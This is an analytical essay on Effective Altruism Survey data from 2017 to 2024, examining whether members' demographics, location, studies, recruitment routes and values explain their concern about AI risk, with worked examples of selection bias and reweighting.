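The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men, 26.3% women and about 5% non-binary or self-described. Three quarters were white. The median age was 31, and the median age of first involvement was 24. The movement has aged slowly since 2014. The table compares these figures with the 2020 US census and the 2021 census of England and Wales.

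| | EA Survey 2024 | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 49% | 49% |
| White | 75% | 58% (excluding Hispanic) | 82% |
| Median age | 31 | 39 | 40 |

The surplus of men is too large for survey error to plausibly explain all of it. Even the survey link with the lowest share of men in 2020 brought in 59%. The age gap is larger than it looks, because the national figures include children and the survey has hardly any. The movement is whiter than the United States and less white than England, so the right comparison depends on where its members live. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024*, warn against such comparisons because education and income are correlated with ethnicity and the movement draws heavily on educated people.

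Education sets members apart at least as much as sex does. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university they had attended, almost 30% named one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% named one in the top 200. Even if none of those who skipped the question attended a top-25 university, nearly a quarter of the whole sample did. Oxford was the most common answer, followed by Cambridge and Harvard, probably in part because the movement recruits there. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that only 11.5% of respondents living in the United States were the first generation of their family to go to university. About 33% of all American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college.

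In 2024, 57% of respondents had full-time jobs and 23% were students. On the political spectrum, 70% placed themselves on the left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7% called themselves libertarian. By comparison, more than a third of American adults describe themselves as conservative. A quarter of respondents were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, which suggests that members' values differ widely from those of most people their age, whatever their views on AI.

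### A Bay Area movement?

Matthews met his computer scientists in Mountain View, and Gebru placed the movement largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, but Elsey and Moss found that only 5.7% of the 2024 respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. London had 6.7%, Washington 3.8% and New York 3.3%. Most respondents lived outside the main hubs, so their concern is harder to explain as a habit of thought picked up from living among people who build AI. The United States accounted for 34.4% of the sample, Britain for 13.5%, the rest of Europe for 32% and all other countries for 20%. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, where the movement's best-known charities work.

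The ranking of the two largest cities is uncertain. One percentage point is about twenty people, and Elsey and Moss caution that an energetic local organiser can raise a city's numbers by urging members to answer. In 2019 the Bay Area led London by 162 respondents to 134. But 5.7% is too far below half for any plausible error to be hiding a majority.

The Bay Area is heavily overrepresented, as critics say. About one in six American respondents lived there, compared with about one in fifty Americans. London is overrepresented too, with about half of British respondents but roughly one in eight of Britain's people. The most committed members are also more concentrated in such hubs than the rest. In 2019, 32% of respondents who put themselves at the highest level of engagement lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, including 15% in the Bay Area alone. In 2024, 72% of respondents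 in Oxford chose the highest level, as did 51% in Washington and 49% in London. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the description of that level uses working for one of the movement's organisations as an example, and those organisations are mostly in the hubs. Still, a journalist who visits a conference or an office will meet a group more concentrated in the hubs than the survey's respondents are.

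People who work on AI safety are probably even more geographically concentrated. The EA Survey's published figures by city cover engagement and demographics but not occupation, so they cannot confirm this, and a survey of effective altruists would miss AI safety researchers who don't consider themselves part of the movement. The best reason to expect it is that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are in the Bay Area, and Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute are in London. This is an inference from the locations of a few employers, not a count of people. If it is correct, someone who knows the movement through AI safety could easily come to think that all effective altruists live in those two places.

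Distance also shields members from other people's ideas less than it once did, since a student in Warsaw can read the same blogs and hear the same podcasts as a programmer in Berkeley. Living among AI companies cannot explain most members' concern, given where they live, but they may have picked up the ideas of people who do.

### How missing answers can distort a comparison

Critics who think effective altruists' concern about AI risk comes from the movement's demographics expect men in the movement to be more worried than women. The survey can test this, but missing answers could create or hide a gap between men and women.

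In a hypothetical movement of 700 men and 300 women, 40% of the men and 25% of the women are concerned about AI. Women who are not concerned have a 20% chance of answering the survey, perhaps because they feel out of place and have stopped reading the newsletter. Everyone else has a 40% chance.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned members | 280 | 75 |
| Unconcerned members | 420 | 225 |
| Concerned respondents | 112 | 30 |
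| Unconcerned respondents | 168 | 45 |
| Share of respondents concerned | 40% | 40% |

The survey would show men and women equally concerned about AI risk, even though men are much more concerned. Women would also make up only 21% of respondents, although they are 30% of members.

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for members who leave. In each group, the odds of concern among respondents are the true odds multiplied by *s*, where *s* is how many times as likely a concerned member is to answer as an unconcerned one. The error in the example arises because *s* is 2 for women and 1 for men. If women answered half as often as men whatever their views, the survey would undercount women but estimate their concern correctly. If concerned members of both sexes were twice as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, the survey would exaggerate concern in both groups, but the ratio of the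 men's odds to the women's would be correct.

An *s* of 2 is probably too high. In the 2020 survey, the odds of rating a longtermist cause highest were about 1.3 times as high among the most willing respondents as among the least willing. If 40% of both women and men were concerned, and *s* were 1.3 for women and 1 for men, the survey would show 46% of women and 40% of men concerned, a spurious gap of six points. A confidence interval would not reveal this bias, because it covers only random error, which is about four points either way for a percentage based on the 504 women in the 2024 survey.

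In one of the 2020 tests, Rethink Priorities looked separately at highly engaged members who had come through the movement's own channels, such as the EA Forum and the newsletter. Of the 78 who had answered late or did not want to be surveyed again, 61% were men, compared with 79% of the 220 who were more willing. But 58% of each group rated a longtermist cause highest. In that small sample, reluctance to answer was related to sex but not to priorities. Missing data of that kind would leave a comparison between men and women roughly intact.

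## Gender, age, ethnicity and place as predictors of concern

If effective altruists worry about AI because so many of them are young white men, then men should be more worried than women, the young more than the old, and white members more than others. Critics who place the movement in Silicon Valley would also expect members there to be more worried than members elsewhere. The EA Survey's analysts have tested all four predictions, though with a different model almost every time. They found a gender gap that was wide in the early surveys and hard to detect by 2024, weak links with age and ethnicity, and some differences between places. In the later surveys, engagement predicted priorities better than any of these.

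### Men and women

The earliest figures are on donations. McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*, reported that among donors, 10.9% of men and 1.6% of women had given to an organisation working on the far future, a category that then included AI risk. The shares giving to poverty charities were much closer, at 50.6% of men and 46% of women. The questionnaire listed only two far-future organisations, one of them MIRI, so the gap may reflect attitudes to those two organisations as much as to the cause.

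In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, AI risk was a top priority for 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women. Climate change was a top priority for more women (15.7%) than men (7.9%). Global poverty was the most common top priority for both.

These figures do not account for other differences between the men and women who responded. For example, according to the geographic part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, women were less likely to belong to the movement's online groups, where AI has more support. The analysts therefore ran a multinomial regression, which estimates how each trait changes the probability of choosing a given cause over global poverty, with the other traits held fixed. The model covered gender, age, diet, career coaching, membership of online groups and how people had joined the movement. Women were still less likely than men to choose AI. According to a technical supplement,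 *Analysis Details*, the analysts left out 403 people who had named several top priorities, but including them changed the estimated effect of gender by less than 1%. The analysts also left out non-binary respondents, who were too few to analyse.

The raw gap is a better guide than the adjusted gap to how much the movement's gender make-up affects its average level of concern. If women were less worried only because fewer of them read LessWrong, the adjusted gap would correctly be zero, because being a man would not in itself make anyone more worried. But a movement with more women would still be less worried on average, as long as the new women read LessWrong as rarely as the present ones do.

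Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, found that the raw gap remained a year later. Men rated AI risk and other threats to human survival higher than women did, while women gave higher ratings to global poverty, mental health, animal welfare and climate change. If men and women did not differ, gaps this large would appear by chance at most three times in a thousand. When respondents had to choose a single broad area, men leaned towards the long-term future, and women most often chose global poverty.

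Dullaghan also ran ordinal regressions, which estimate how much each trait raises the odds of a higher rating on the five-point scale. He highlighted only associations with an odds ratio close to two or above. These included gender for climate change, which men were 1.9 times less likely to prioritise. For AI risk, they included LessWrong membership but not gender, so any gender gap on AI that remained after adjustment was probably modest.

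Dullaghan was cautious about the model because it assumes that a trait has the same effect at every step of the scale. For example, if being a man doubles the odds of rating AI at least "significant resources", it must also double the odds of rating it a top priority. He thought some traits very likely broke this assumption, but he could not identify which ones. Many of the predictors also overlapped, since highly engaged members are likely to be on the EA Forum, and he warned that this tends to inflate the estimates.

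Rethink Priorities analysed the 2020 survey with a linear mixed model, which accounts for each person rating many causes and for some people rating everything highly. The analysts first averaged each person's ratings within three groups: longtermist causes, neartermist causes, and "meta" causes such as building the movement. They then modelled these averages using only engagement and gender, coded as male or non-male. Non-male respondents rated neartermist causes higher at every level of engagement. On longtermist causes, the gender difference disappeared among more engaged respondents.

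Either persuasion or selection could explain that disappearance. The model also left out age and ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the men and women at each level were otherwise alike.

Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* covers the cause ratings given by about 3,000 of the 3,567 respondents counted in *EA Survey 2022*. Elsey and Moss subtracted each person's average rating of neartermist causes from their average rating of longtermist ones, then regressed the difference jointly on age, year of joining, white ethnicity, being a man, being a student, high engagement and living in the United States. Men, white respondents and younger respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes, but high engagement had the strongest association. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one, compared with 26% and 31% among the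 less engaged.

Elsey and Moss highlight that men gave lower ratings to animal welfare and to the two neartermist causes they examined separately, but they do not list a higher rating of longtermist causes among the findings for men. The 2020 result was similar, at least for engaged members. Suppose a woman rates AI 4 and global health 5, while a man rates AI 4 and global health 3. They are equally concerned about AI, but his difference score is two points higher than hers, and only he would name AI as his top priority. Some of the gender gap in the EA Survey probably reflects a difference in how much people care about poverty, not in how much they worry about AI. This cannot explain the whole gap, because in 2018 and 2019 men also gave AI itself a higher average rating.

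The 2024 survey used nearly the same traits as predictors but left out residence in the United States. High engagement was again the strongest predictor. Women and non-binary respondents gave climate change and mental health higher priority than men did, but the analysts did not highlight a gender difference on AI. When respondents divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes, being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to the longtermist group. A more flexible model that does not assume linear effects predicted new answers about as well as the regressions.

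| Survey | What the analysts modelled | Traits in the model | Result for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Choice of a single top priority | Gender, age, diet, online groups, coaching, route into the movement | More likely to choose AI |
| 2019 | Rating of each cause | Mostly as in 2018, plus engagement | Higher AI rating before adjustment; not among the largest associations after it |
| 2020 | Average ratings of three groups of causes | Gender and engagement | Lower neartermist ratings; no longtermist gap among the engaged |
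| 2022 | Longtermist minus neartermist rating | Age, year of joining, ethnicity, gender, student status, engagement, US residence | Leaned more longtermist |
| 2024 | Rating of each cause; division of resources | As in 2022, without US residence | Marginally more resources for longtermist causes |

No survey found women more worried about AI than men, and the most recent one found little difference. The gap seems to have shrunk between 2018 and 2024, but the outcomes measured and the controls used changed too much to be sure.

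The link between engagement and concern also does not seem to be an effect of gender. Men's opinions could produce this link if the most engaged members were more often men, but Moss reports that in 2024, 36.9% of respondents who worked at one of the movement's organisations were women or non-binary, compared with 29.1% of those who did not. Staff are only some of the highly engaged members, but they are the ones critics most often have in mind.

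### Age and ethnicity

Younger members lean towards AI, as the critics would expect. In the 2018 survey, older respondents were more likely to make climate change their top priority and younger ones more likely to choose AI. In 2022, older respondents rated neartermist causes higher and longtermist causes lower, and the combined effect on the gap between the two ratings was substantial. The 2022 model also included year of joining, so this was not simply a difference between veterans and newcomers. By 2024, age had no substantial relationship with how respondents divided the movement's resources. Being a student made little difference in either survey.

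These estimates describe a narrow range of ages. *EA Survey 2024* notes that most respondents are between 20 and 40. The regressions provide some evidence about how a 38-year-old member differs from a 23-year-old, but very little about what 60-year-olds would think if more of them joined.

Ethnicity is an even weaker predictor. In 2018, analysts found that race added little to their early models. In 2022, white respondents rated neartermist causes slightly lower and leaned slightly more towards longtermist ones, and in 2024 analysts found no substantial relationship between ethnicity and the division of resources. The 2022 effect is hard to interpret because the model sorted people only into white and not white, and the second group combines, for example, Asian Americans with people living in India or Brazil. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that respondents outside Europe, Britain and the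 United States gave AI lower ratings, and global poverty and climate change higher ones. The 2022 model's only information about place was whether a person lived in America, so a difference between countries could appear as a difference between ethnic groups.

### Place

The Bay Area's reputation has some basis, since 62.7% of respondents there put AI at or near the top in 2017, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But only about 55 of the roughly 1,470 people who rated causes lived there, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. One commenter thought it misleading to apply significance tests to a non-random sample. An analyst replied that the reports try to describe only the people in the sample, not the whole movement. The same caution applies to every p-value in this series.

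The gap had little effect on the average because few respondents lived in the Bay Area. In a comment on the report, one of its analysts said the area had 3.7% of all respondents and 9.6% of those who made AI the top priority. Without Bay Area respondents, the share who did so would have been about 15% instead of 16%. In 2024, when 5.7% of respondents lived there, a gap as wide as the one in 2017 would have accounted for only about one point of the roughly 70% who put AI at or near the top.

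For 2020, Rethink Priorities compared average ratings across the eight cities with the most respondents and a ninth group for everywhere else. Bay Area respondents rated AI risk higher than those in Chicago and those outside the eight cities, and Oxford respondents rated it higher than those in Chicago. The analysts did not highlight any gap on AI between the Bay Area and London or Oxford. Nine groups make 36 pairs, so if each pair had a 5% chance of showing a spurious difference, there would be nearly two such differences on average. Rethink Priorities used a Bonferroni correction for its country comparisons, which requires stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows, and it appears to have done the same for cities.

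The correction guards against chance findings but not against other differences between the cities. Members in the hubs tend to be more engaged, and more engaged members tend to be more concerned about AI wherever they live. Unlike her age, a member's address may depend on her opinion of AI, for example if she moved to Berkeley to work on AI safety. In 2024, 34.1% of respondents living in Britain and 12.4% of those living in the United States came from another country. So some of the concern in the hubs probably comes from people who were already concerned when they moved there.

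Differences between countries have been less stable. In 2018, 13.99% of British respondents made AI a top priority, compared with 20.32% of Americans and 21.55% of Germans. Rethink Priorities noted that American support was close to the survey average, despite the country's reputation for preoccupation with AI. Four years later, *EA Survey 2022 Geography* by Elsey and Moss found that British respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes than Americans did. The 2024 survey found the same, with a difference of about 0.18 points in average scores.

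The scores in both countries had a standard deviation of around 1, so a difference of 0.18 is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen British respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 55% of the time. The British respondents were about two and a half years younger than the Americans and more engaged, with 41% at the highest level of engagement compared with 24%. The comparison did not adjust for age or engagement, both of which would push the British score up.

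In 2024 the score was the average rating of biosecurity, nuclear security, AI and other threats to human survival, minus the average rating of global health and mental health. Someone who rates each of the four longtermist causes 4, global health 5 and mental health 2 gets a score of +0.5, although global health is her highest priority. Elsey and Moss warn against reading a positive score as an overall preference for longtermist causes, because most members rate mental health low, which lowers the neartermist average. They think the score is useful for comparing places, but a higher score in one country could come from its members' views on mental health or pandemics rather than AI risk. In 2024, however, British respondents did rate AI risk itself relatively higher than Americans did.

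The order of countries changed between 2018 and the later surveys, which is a reason to doubt that nationality itself has much effect on concern. In 2018, 46.3% of British respondents had taken the pledge of Giving What We Can, which had historically focused on global poverty. American respondents were more likely than others to belong to LessWrong, where support for AI as a cause was higher. National differences of this size may just reflect which of the movement's organisations recruited most successfully in each country.

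The 2024 analysts first ran regressions in which living in the United States seemed to affect ratings of AI, climate change, mental health and other threats to human survival. They then predicted the ratings for each country separately with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The predictions varied a good deal between countries, but those for the United States were in line with most of the others. A few countries far from the general trend, such as the Philippines and India, had probably produced the apparent American effect.

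Suppose Americans rate AI 3.9 on average, and nine out of ten people elsewhere also rate it 3.9, but the tenth rates it 2.9. The average outside America is then 3.8, so the regression would show Americans as more concerned than people elsewhere, although they agree with 90% of them. The analysts decided that comparing the United States with the rest of the world was not meaningful and dropped the variable. The 2022 regressions included it and showed a small negative association between living in America and support for longtermist causes, but this result may have the same flaw.

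### Changing the share of men

A reweighting calculation shows how much the surplus of men could affect the average. If *m* is the share of men, *M* the men's average rating of AI and *W* the average of everyone else, then

movement's average = *m* × *M* + (1 − *m*) × *W*

In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men. If that share fell to 50% and the average ratings of AI among men and women stayed the same, the overall average would change by 0.188 times the difference between them. If we assume that men rate AI 0.3 points higher than women on the five-point scale, the overall average would fall by about 0.06. It was just below 4 (a near-top priority) in 2024, so it would still be just below 4 with equal numbers of men and women.

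In the 2018 survey, the share of men who made AI a top priority was 13.3 percentage points higher than the share of women. If the gap was the same in 2024, when 35% of respondents made AI a top priority, surveying equal numbers of men and women would have lowered that figure by 2.5 points (0.188 × 13.3), to 32.5%. The gap may have widened in percentage points, however, as AI became more popular with everyone. In 2018, the odds that a man would make AI a top priority were about 2.8 times a woman's. If that ratio held in 2024, about 42% of men and 20% of women would have done so, and equal numbers of each would lower the overall share to about 31%. This estimate is probably too low, since the 2024 analysis highlighted no gender difference on AI.

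The surplus of men is too small for a difference between men's and women's ratings to change the average much. Lowering the average by one point would require a gap of about 5.3 points (1 / 0.188), but the ends of the scale are only four points apart.

But the calculation assumes that the women who would join a more balanced movement have the same views as the women already in it. That is reasonable for checking whether the survey counted too many of the existing men, but not for estimating how far the movement's concern depends on who joins, because the women who joined may be unusual. The example below uses invented figures for a source population with equal numbers of men and women.

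| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Source population | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Concerned about AI | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Concerned people who join | 300 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Unconcerned people who join | 425 (0.5%) | 190 (0.2%) |
| Share of members concerned | 41% | 34% |

In a hypothetical example, concerned men and women join the movement at the same rate, but unconcerned women are less than half as likely to join as unconcerned men, perhaps because they see mostly men there and no strong reason to stay. Only 10% of the source population is concerned about AI, but 39% of the movement is, even though nobody changed their mind. The movement is 71% male, and reweighting it to equal numbers of men and women only lowers the concerned share to 38%. This could wrongly suggest that the make-up of the movement hardly matters. The women in it are almost as concerned as the men because so few unconcerned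 women joined.

Outside the movement, women may not be less concerned than men, and surveys of the general public have found them more likely to expect harm from AI. The problem with reweighting does not depend on the example's assumption that women are less concerned. If 10% of both sexes were concerned and the joining rates were the same as in the table, the women in the movement would be more worried than the men, and reweighting would raise the movement's average slightly, even though selection would still account for all of its concern.

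Real recruitment could also have a much larger effect than reweighting predicts. In the example, if unconcerned women began to join at the same rate as unconcerned men, the movement would gain 285 women. Men would then make up 56% of members, and the share concerned about AI would fall from 39% to 31%, whereas reweighting the original members to 56% men predicts a fall to 38%.

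## What people studied, how they arrived and what they already valued

Members' sex, age, ethnicity and country are poor predictors of how much they worry about AI. What they studied, how they joined the movement and what they value might be better ones. When Matthews described the people he met in 2015, he wrote about the tech industry as well as race and sex. The evidence is strongest for values and weakest for subjects. But subjects have the advantage that most members chose theirs before they got involved, whereas people can start reading LessWrong or come to care about the far future after joining.

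### Subjects and jobs

According to Rethink Priorities, computer science was the most common subject among EA Survey respondents in 2018, followed by mathematics and philosophy. Most had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). So there were many computer scientists, as Matthews thought, but mathematicians and philosophers were also prominent, as Wiblin had said of the early believers in AI risk.

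Matthews also thought tech workers dominated the movement. In 2018 the most common named fields of work were tech, education and non-profits, but the most common answer was "other", at 14%. Tech therefore made up at most about 14% of answers, a large share for one industry but far from dominant. Another 27% of respondents were full-time students.

Jobs are poor evidence of entry selection because people who worry about AI may go and work on it. In the 2018 survey, respondents who had changed career because of effective altruism rated AI higher than others did. If tech workers were more worried than teachers, that alone wouldn't show whether the job or the worry came first.

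People usually take their degree before they start to worry about AI, so a link between the subject they studied and their concern would be better evidence. The EA Survey's analysts have published little on this link. Their 2018 report lists no subject among the notable predictors of AI ratings. In 2019 Dullaghan left subject out of the regressions, fearing that "any selections would be due to cherry-picking or some other bias", and the 2022 and 2024 regressions did not include it either. Dullaghan's fear is reasonable, because comparing many subjects on many causes would turn up some differences by chance. But analysts can avoid this by deciding in advance which subjects to group together and which cause to test.

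The 2019 report contains one analysis that includes field of study. Kim Cuddington used multiple correspondence analysis, which draws a map on which answers that tend to come from the same people lie close together. The map covered 1,307 respondents and included their subject, gender, education, politics, group memberships and activity in the movement. Activity shaped the map most. When Cuddington removed the activity variables, membership, involvement and diet became the important ones. Field of study did not stand out either time, which is some evidence against a strong link between subject and priorities. However, the map shows only the broadest patterns across all the variables, so there could still be a moderate link between, say, computer science and AI ratings.

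In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The published findings don't break down the answers by what people studied, but they do separate people by occupation. The effective altruists outside alignment rated global health, animal welfare and cause prioritisation as more promising than AI risk, whereas AI risk and global health tied in the 2024 EA Survey.

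Part of the difference must come from leaving out people who work on AI, who presumably rate it highly. The question was also different, since a small, neglected cause can be more "promising" than a large one without deserving more money. The AE Studio respondents expected their fellow members to put AI and other existential risks first, and predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while respondents expected more than 40% to agree. A newcomer who defers to the movement's apparent consensus on AI may therefore overestimate how much its members agree.

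Better evidence on field of study comes from people who had mostly never heard of the movement. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) surveyed 938 New York University students for *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*. The students gave their views after reading short texts on effective altruism and on threats to human survival, including AI. STEM students were more interested than others in a career reducing the risk from AI (a correlation of 0.23, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one), and humanities students were less interested (−0.15). But field of study had no robust relationship with how plausible students found the argument that uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction.

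So the scientists were no more convinced than the others, but more of them could see themselves working on the problem. That would be enough to select people by profession. A movement that steers people towards careers in AI safety has more to offer a programmer than an equally worried historian, so the programmer is probably more likely to join and stay.

It is less clear which fields of study the movement reaches. At NYU, students of STEM and social science were slightly more likely than others to know what effective altruism was, and students of arts and media slightly less likely. In a Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, people who had studied the humanities seemed more likely than others to have heard of it. Philosophy courses may be the reason. In that sample, 11.2% claimed to have heard of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement, and only 1.3% to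 have heard of 80,000 Hours. Students may hear of effective altruism in other ways on a campus with an active student group.

### LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and other ways in

In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 15.8% from 80,000 Hours. When respondents could name everything that had helped them get involved, 59.2% named 80,000 Hours. Women were more likely than men to have heard of the movement from a personal contact, and men were about twice as likely as women to have found it through LessWrong.

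In Dullaghan's 2019 estimates, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of non-members of making AI a top priority, with the other traits in the model held fixed. People who got into effective altruism through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of prioritising AI.

The odds ratio of 2.5 for LessWrong members compares odds, not probabilities, so members were less than 2.5 times as likely as non-members to make AI a top priority. If 20% of non-members did so, their odds were 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.5 gives members odds of 0.625, which is a share of 38%, not 50%. If half of non-members did so, the same ratio would imply 71% of members. The ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 3.4, so if the non-members' share was 20%, the members' share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 46%. For 80,000 Hours, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.4, the same 20% assumption gives a share of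 32%, plausibly between 27% and 38%.

In 2018 Rethink Priorities found that people who had become involved through Giving What We Can were more likely to choose global poverty as their top cause and less likely to choose AI. In 2019 people who had come through The Life You Can Save, an organisation that grew out of Singer's book on poverty, had 2.3 times the odds of giving poverty a higher rating.

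These patterns look like entry selection, since each organisation seems to have attracted people who already shared its interests. The evidence for LessWrong is weaker than it looks, because the 2019 question was about membership at the time of the survey. Someone might have joined effective altruism for the bednets, become worried about AI, and then signed up to LessWrong to read more. Giving What We Can shows that the people who enter the movement through an organisation can differ from its members, because committed effective altruists take its pledge whatever brought them in. People who entered through it favoured poverty as a cause, but Moss reported in a comment on *EA Survey* that respondents who had taken the pledge supported longtermist causes significantly more strongly than those who had not.

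People's later opinions cannot have caused them to enter the movement through 80,000 Hours. But 80,000 Hours gives career advice and has strongly recommended careers in AI safety, so its readers may have arrived with an interest in AI or acquired one from its articles. The same uncertainty applies to its career coaching. When Dullaghan made respondents choose one broad cause, those who had received coaching were 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future. The coaches may have persuaded them, or people with an interest in AI may have been keener to apply.

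The LessWrong finding also seems to conflict with the 2020 survey, in which people who followed links from LessWrong and Slate Star Codex were less likely than average to rate a longtermist cause highest. The most likely explanation is these respondents' low engagement, which averaged 2.6 out of 5, since less engaged people lean towards poverty and climate change. Dullaghan, by contrast, compared LessWrong members with equally engaged non-members.

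### What 2 to 15% explained means

Dullaghan's models explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in members' answers, and no model for 2018 explained more than 17%. A model that explained all of it would let an analyst predict a member's answer exactly from her groups, route into effective altruism, diet and demographics. For models of choices and ratings, the percentage is an approximation that tends to be low.

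A model can explain little of the variation and still include a large effect. Suppose one respondent in five is a LessWrong member, and that 38% of members and 20% of non-members make AI a top priority. Most people would call that a big difference, but membership explains only about 3% of the variation, because most respondents are not members and most members still don't make AI a top priority.

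Dullaghan took the low figures as a reminder that cause priorities cannot be reduced to belonging to a certain group. This is right about differences between members, and it counts against the view that the movement divides neatly into rationalists who worry about AI and other members who don't. But the critics' main claim is about the difference between members and outsiders, and the figures have almost no bearing on that. Suppose 20% of a source population enjoys abstract argument, and that half of those people, and nobody else, would make AI a top priority. If only people who enjoy abstract argument join the movement, 50% of members will make AI a top priority, compared with 10% of the source population. Enjoying abstract argument would explain the whole gap but none of the variation among members, because they all enjoy it.

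Selection can also create associations among members that don't exist outside the movement. Suppose that half of 1,000 people enjoy abstract argument, half care strongly about poverty, and the two traits are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of the traits joins, the movement has 750 members. Of the 500 who enjoy abstract argument, 250 care strongly about poverty. The other 250 members all do, because otherwise they would not have joined. A survey of the movement would find that members who enjoy abstract argument are much less likely to care strongly about poverty, although this is untrue of the original 1,000 people. In 2019, LessWrong members had about twice the odds of putting global poverty in a lower category. Selection may explain some of that difference, so it is risky to treat it as an effect of reading LessWrong.

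The models also left out what members value, and that turns out to predict their priorities rather well.

### Longtermism and long shots

The 2022 survey was the first to ask respondents whether they agreed with ideas common in the movement. Elsey and Moss report the results in *EA Survey*.

| Idea | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
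| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I am roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then likelier to achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

Members were divided on the long-term future, with answers peaking at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" and fewer people in the middle. People who agreed with one of the first four ideas tended to agree with the others (correlations between 0.21 and 0.47) and to prioritise AI. Men, younger respondents and highly engaged respondents agreed with these ideas more, which may be one reason those groups leaned towards longtermist causes.

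In the comments, Moss reported a correlation of 0.457 between agreeing that the long-term future matters most and preferring longtermist causes to neartermist ones. He called this appreciably strong for a single question and a noisy measure of priorities. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, about 21%, which is more than any of the 2019 models explained using a long list of traits. The comparison is rough, because the 2019 models predicted different measures of priorities.

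A high correlation here is unsurprising, because people who agree that the far future matters most and then favour causes that protect it are giving nearly the same answer twice. The correlation also does not show whether the longtermism or the worry about AI came first.

Moss thought that the name "longtermist" misdescribes what separates the two groups. The question about low-probability, high-impact projects predicted priorities about as well as the one about the future, and he suspected that the difference had more to do with how people judge evidence than with how much they care about future generations. In unpublished work on the general public, he had similarly found that people objected to longtermism more because they thought nobody could influence the far future than because they did not care about it. Another commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk expect advanced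 AI soon, so they can think the risk is urgent without being concerned about distant generations.

These results also bear on why the movement settled on AI rather than pandemics. The four ideas were much less strongly associated with support for biosecurity and nuclear security than with support for work on AI risk. A person can worry about the next pandemic without accepting long odds or caring about digital minds. So if the movement attracts people who hold these ideas, or teaches the ideas to people after they join, its members will be more receptive to the case for working on AI risk than to the case for biosecurity.

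Attitudes to experts may also matter. Members who wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts were outnumbered two to one, and in 2024 respondents who gave AI a high priority were especially likely to oppose this. For most of the movement's history, few mainstream experts shared its worry about AI, so people who deferred to experts had a reason to stay away.

### Would they have joined anyway?

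If members came for the movement's general ideas, the causes it happened to favour would have had little influence on who joined. In a supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024, Elsey and Moss asked members whether the movement's principles or its causes had attracted them more. Respondents strongly tended to say the principles.

They were less sure when asked more concretely whether they would still have got involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority (57.2%) thought it at least probable that they would have, 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not, and the remaining 11% or so were in between.

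Nearly a third is a large minority, and the true figure could be higher. People like to think that they act on principle, and few can say with confidence what they would have done years ago in different circumstances. Respondents to a supplementary survey are also likely to be more attached to the movement than most members. The answers do not show how many people joined for AI, since many of them were interested in global poverty at the time, but they do suggest that the causes a movement advertises affect who joins it. If effective altruists stopped talking about malaria, the movement would lose some recruits who would have joined because of that cause and perhaps been persuaded about AI later.

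Most people would have been selected by their attraction to effective altruism's ideas. Someone who joins because she wants to compare all causes by their expected benefit may have no opinion about AI, but she is already inclined to accept an argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous number of lives.

### Outsiders who already agree

The NYU survey gives some idea of how many people outside the movement are receptive in this way. Only 7.4% of the students could show that they knew what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, 25% agreed strongly with it (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). Caviola and colleagues classed 8.8% of students (83 people) as especially sympathetic because they agreed with the introduction, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two psychological scales. Effectiveness-focus measures how far people put effectiveness ahead of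 other considerations when they help, and expansive altruism measures how willing they are to help others, including strangers far away.

Only 14.5% of the 83 clearly knew of effective altruism, and six belonged to its group at the university. The researchers estimated that about 3,800 of NYU's 50,000 or so students would be very sympathetic to it but had never heard of it.

The sympathetic students did not closely resemble the movement's members. They were more liberal than the other students. They also included slightly more men and more STEM students, but with only 83 people these differences could easily be chance. In the whole sample, agreement was not related to sex or to scores on the SAT (the American university entrance test). If NYU is typical, the movement's surplus of young men arises when people hear of it, turn up or decide to stay, rather than because its basic ideas appeal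 mainly to young men.

Agreeing takes little effort, and few students went further. While 27% said they wanted to sign up for a newsletter, only 2.3% of the sample clicked on the link, and the newsletter gained at most two subscribers with NYU addresses in that period. Caviola and colleagues suggest that sympathetic students who had not yet found the movement may be less curious, less proactive or less able to act on its ideas than those who already had.

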